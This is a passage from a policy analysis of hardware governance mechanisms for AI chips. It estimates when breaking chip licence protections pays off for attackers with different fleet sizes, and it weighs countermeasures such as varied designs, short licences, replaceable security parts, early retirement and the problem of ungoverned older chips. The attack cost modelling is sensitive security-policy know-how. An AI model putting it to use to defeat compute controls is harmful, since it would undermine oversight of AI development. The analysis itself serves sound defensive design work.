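| 1,000,000 | $30 billion | 2.8 years | 5.5 years | 7.0 years |

For the smallest fleet, the attack loses money even if it works on the first day. For a million chips with a six-year life, the protection has to last for 91% of that life, because even a small remaining share is worth more than $1 billion. Obsolescence therefore helps least against whoever holds the most chips. A fleet of a million is large but plausible. In January 2026 the world had computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100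 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so a million H100s would have been about 7% of the total.

Only the ratio of C to V₀ matters, so a cheaper attack has the same effect as a larger fleet. If someone could break the 100,000 chips for $100 million, the protection would again have to last 5.5 years. The $1 billion budget is an assumption about a well-defended chip, and the published attacks on confidential computing cost a tiny fraction of that.

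Per-chip work lowers T* for large fleets. Suppose unlocking each chip also costs $5,000, which is about a week of a technician's time if labour and equipment together cost $250,000 a year. T* for a million six-year chips then falls from 5.5 years to 3.7. T* never rises above 4.0 years, however large the fleet, because after that a chip has less than $5,000 of use left. A designer who expects an attacker with a very large fleet should probably spend more on making the break hard to repeat than on delaying it.

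Uncertainty about the date has the opposite effect. If the break is equally likely to come two years before or two years after the 2.7-year mark, it is worth $1.3 billion on average and the attack is profitable. The average time to a break would have to be 3.3 years to remove the profit.

These figures apply to an attacker who cannot get a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms published in April 2026, argues that for companies and other non-state attackers, breaking the protection only has to cost more than complying. That standard is much easier to meet. If complying costs a company 5% of each chip's value, breaking the protection saves it at most $150 million across the whole fleet, so it would not spend $1 billion on an attack. Against states, the survey recommends designing the protection so that attacks leave evidence an inspector can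 find.

### Which inputs matter most

In the base case, a break after three years on chips that last six is worth $0.87 billion. The next table changes one input at a time, using the ranges from earlier sections, and keeps the fleet's total value at $3 billion.

| Input | Range | Value of the break | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to break | 8 years to 1 year | $0 to $2.07 billion | $2.07 billion |
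| Carry-over | None to half | $0.87 to $1.70 billion | $0.83 billion |
| Life of the chip | 4 to 8 years | $0.45 to $1.04 billion | $0.59 billion |
| Sales | All on one day to evenly over two years | $0.87 to $1.41 billion | $0.54 billion |
| Fall in yearly value (λ) | 0.4 to 0.2 | $0.69 to $1.06 billion | $0.37 billion |

The time to break ranks first partly because nobody knows it well, so its range is wide, but it also matters more year for year. The payoff is $1.38 billion if the break comes a year earlier and $0.49 billion if it comes a year later, a difference of $0.89 billion. The same shift in the end of the chip's life makes a difference of only $0.26 billion. A limited research budget is therefore better spent on testing the protection than on refining estimates of depreciation.

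Carry-over probably matters more than its row shows, because reused work saves money as well as time. If half the work carries over, the next attack might cost $500 million instead of $1 billion, which would raise T* from 2.7 years to 4.0. The attack would also take half as long, so a design would be safe only if an attack from scratch took almost eight years.

The chip's lifespan would rank second if its range extended down to three years, because the break would then be worth nothing. Otherwise, I find it hard to separate its effect from that of staggered sales, since the two differences are nearly equal. The figure for staggered sales assumes that chips sold later are still worth $30,000 each. If falling rents have made them worth less, the break is worth $1.01 billion, just enough to cover the cost of the attack.

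λ comes last, but a lasting shortage could push it outside the range in the table. In May 2026 CNAS reported that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier. Zeoli's spot prices, which start at the peak of the 2023 shortage, show a long fall instead. If rents stayed level for a chip's whole life, λ would be zero, a break after three years would be worth $1.5 billion, and T* would be 4.0 years.

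### Protection that only has to buy time

Video-game publishers already pay for protection that they expect to fail. Many use Denuvo, software that makes PC games harder to copy. In 2024, William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina published a study of 86 games that used Denuvo between 2014 and 2022. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week after release cost a game 20% of its revenue, while a crack after six weeks cost 5%. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that the average loss was close to zero after twelve weeks.

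These are estimates based on player counts and user reviews, because Volckmann had no sales figures. In DSOGaming's *Irdeto's latest report major sports title illegally downloaded 355k times*, Denuvo's managing director also stresses early sales and puts the critical period at 14 days. However, Denuvo has an interest in publishers worrying about launch day.

The precedent supports setting a target in time instead of trying to build something unbreakable. But games lose their value far faster than chips. The loss from a crack falls from 20% to 5% in about five weeks, so it halves every two and a half weeks. At λ = 0.3, a chip's yearly value halves every 2.3 years. Twelve weeks for a game therefore correspond to about eleven years for a chip, which is longer than most chips stay in use.

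Volckmann sees little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, since players dislike its technical side effects. A regulator could similarly stop requiring licences for a chip's last year, when the whole fleet in the example has only about $210 million of use left. That would be a mistake if the regulator is worried about an attacker who needs a fixed capability, because that attacker may want old chips as much as new ones.

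### What the design choices cost

A longer protection target takes more design time. Serge Leef, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA, said that designing a modern chip could take six to nine months, and twice as long if it had to be secure, according to I-Connect007's *DARPA Seeks to Make Scalable On-Chip Security Pervasive*. His estimate is several years old, and a company that reuses its security hardware can spread the work over many products. If the extra six to nine months delayed a launch, falling rents would reduce the chips' value by 14% to 20%, or $420 million to $600 million for this fleet.

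Stronger protection also takes up space on the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the transistor budget of Petrie's security blocks as tight once designers add defences against power measurements and induced faults. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 5% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%.

Enclosures that react to tampering can go off by accident, as O'Gara and colleagues warn. Suppose each chip averages one false alarm every hundred years. A training job on 16,384 chips, like Meta's for Llama 3, would have one about every two days. A group of 100,000 chips would have 1,000 false alarms a year, and if each one permanently disabled a new chip, the owners would lose $30 million a year. The enclosures can also keep technicians from repairing the chips.

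A cheaper approach is to match exports to the protection that chips already have. In its 2024 report, CNAS suggests export licences that depend on both the destination and the chip's security features. The fleet calculation could set a limit on the number of chips per buyer. A design that holds for three years keeps a $1 billion attack unprofitable for anyone with fewer than about 115,000 chips that have a six-year life. The cost is lost sales, and the limit fails if a smuggler can pool chips from several buyers. CNAS also recommends a public prize for finding security flaws in today's AI chips, which would be a cheap way to learn about T before relying on it.

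**Varied designs** divide a large fleet into smaller ones. If a million chips come in ten unrelated designs, each attack unlocks only 100,000, and T* drops from 5.5 years to 2.7. If the first attack costs $1 billion and each later one half as much, T* is 3.8 years, even if reusing earlier work saves no time. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building key parts from circuits that the maker can reconfigure, where performance allows. But the maker has to test every version, and a flaw may go unnoticed for longer in a design that fewer people examine.

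Short licences limit what someone can earn from diverted chips without breaking their protection, but the length of the licence makes no difference once a break works. In the six-year case, a fleet that disappears just after renewal can earn about $3 million on a one-day licence, $89 million on a one-month licence and $930 million on a one-year licence. The one-year figure is nearly a third of the fleet's lifetime value.

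Frequent renewal makes honest owners depend on the licence provider. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a lost connection. For blocks that rely on a stored secret, it proposes monthly licences, because each licence can reveal 50 of the secret's 10,000 bits and daily licences could reveal the whole secret in 200 days. For sites without a constant connection, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes periodic renewal combined with inspections.

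Replaceable security parts would let a maker set an attacker back without replacing the accelerator. Suppose each part takes three years to break from scratch and the maker replaces it every two years. If none of the attacker's work on one part carries over to the next, the attacker never breaks a part before it is replaced. If half carries over, the attacker breaks the second part just as the third arrives, and breaks the third after five and a half years, when the fleet has about $96 million of use left.

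This works only on owners who accept the new part. An open adversary can refuse it, lose the licence in year two, and run the chips without one from year three. A removable part also gives attackers another connection to attack, and O'Gara and colleagues identify the connections between components as a possible weakness. They suggest pairing components so that none of them works with a substitute, but the maker would then need a secure way to approve genuine replacements.

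Early retirement shortens L. If owners must hand in their chips after four years, a break after two years is worth $0.89 billion instead of $1.38 billion, and T* falls from 2.7 years to 1.8. Lawful owners lose about $4,900 of use per chip, or $490 million across the fleet. They would resist early retirement most during a shortage. According to CNAS, Meta is extending the planned life of some older data centres because it cannot buy new servers fast enough. Early retirement could be effective against a covert attacker who has to appear to obey the rules, but an open adversary would keep the chips.

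### Long lives and the chips without built-in rules

A second problem with long chip lives is that chips sold before the rules existed also stay in use longer. An attacker who can get enough of those doesn't need to break a chip's protections. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably already undermined US controls significantly.

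The formula for remaining value also describes how quickly governed chips take over. Suppose the world's AI computing power grows by a factor g each year, every chip lasts L years, and every chip sold after a certain date is governed. After t years, the ungoverned share of computing power is

(g^(−t) − g^(−L)) / (1 − g^(−L)),

which is the earlier formula with ln(g) in place of λ.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Life of the chip | Ungoverned after 2 years | Ungoverned after 4 years |
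|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | 3 years | 10% | 0% |
| 2.6 times | 6 years | 15% | 2% |
| 1.5 times | 3 years | 21% | 0% |
| 1.5 times | 6 years | 39% | 12% |

At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, new chips far outweigh old ones no matter how long chips last. If growth slows, chip lifespan matters much more.

A small share can still be a large number of chips. If the rules start in January 2030 and computing power grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year from the 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026, about 76 million H100 equivalents would be ungoverned at that point. Four years later, 46 million of them would still be running if chips last six years, and none if they last three. Faster growth before 2030 would make these old chips a smaller share of the later total but leave more of them, which is why O'Gara and colleagues consider delay so harmful.

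*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the most demanding mechanisms would take six to more than eight years to develop and spread widely. It uses CNAS's estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread. It also estimates that governments will lose the power to require such mechanisms between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train models across scattered sites.

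Together, the two stages would take 5.5 to 8 years, so work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. That is too late for the earlier date and leaves little time before the later one. The dates for the window and the assumption that development starts promptly are both one author's judgement. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay, allows more time for fully tamper-proof chips and, counting from early 2026, estimates wide deployment between 2032 and 2037.

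The essay also lists ways to deal with the old chips sooner. A firmware update could reach many of them quickly but would give weak protection. Adding security hardware to existing servers might take two to four years, and retrofitted parts are easier to attack than built-in ones. Replacing the chips in major data centres might take three to five years. Scrapping all the old chips would be faster but far more expensive. If each of the 15 million H100 equivalents had only $10,000 of value left, the loss would be $150 billion.

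A retirement rule that covered only governed chips could slow the changeover. A buyer who must give up a chip after four years gets only 84% of its value, so a chip worth $30,000 without the rule is worth about $25,100 with it. The rule doesn't reduce the value of an old chip without built-in rules, so its owner has one more reason to keep it running.
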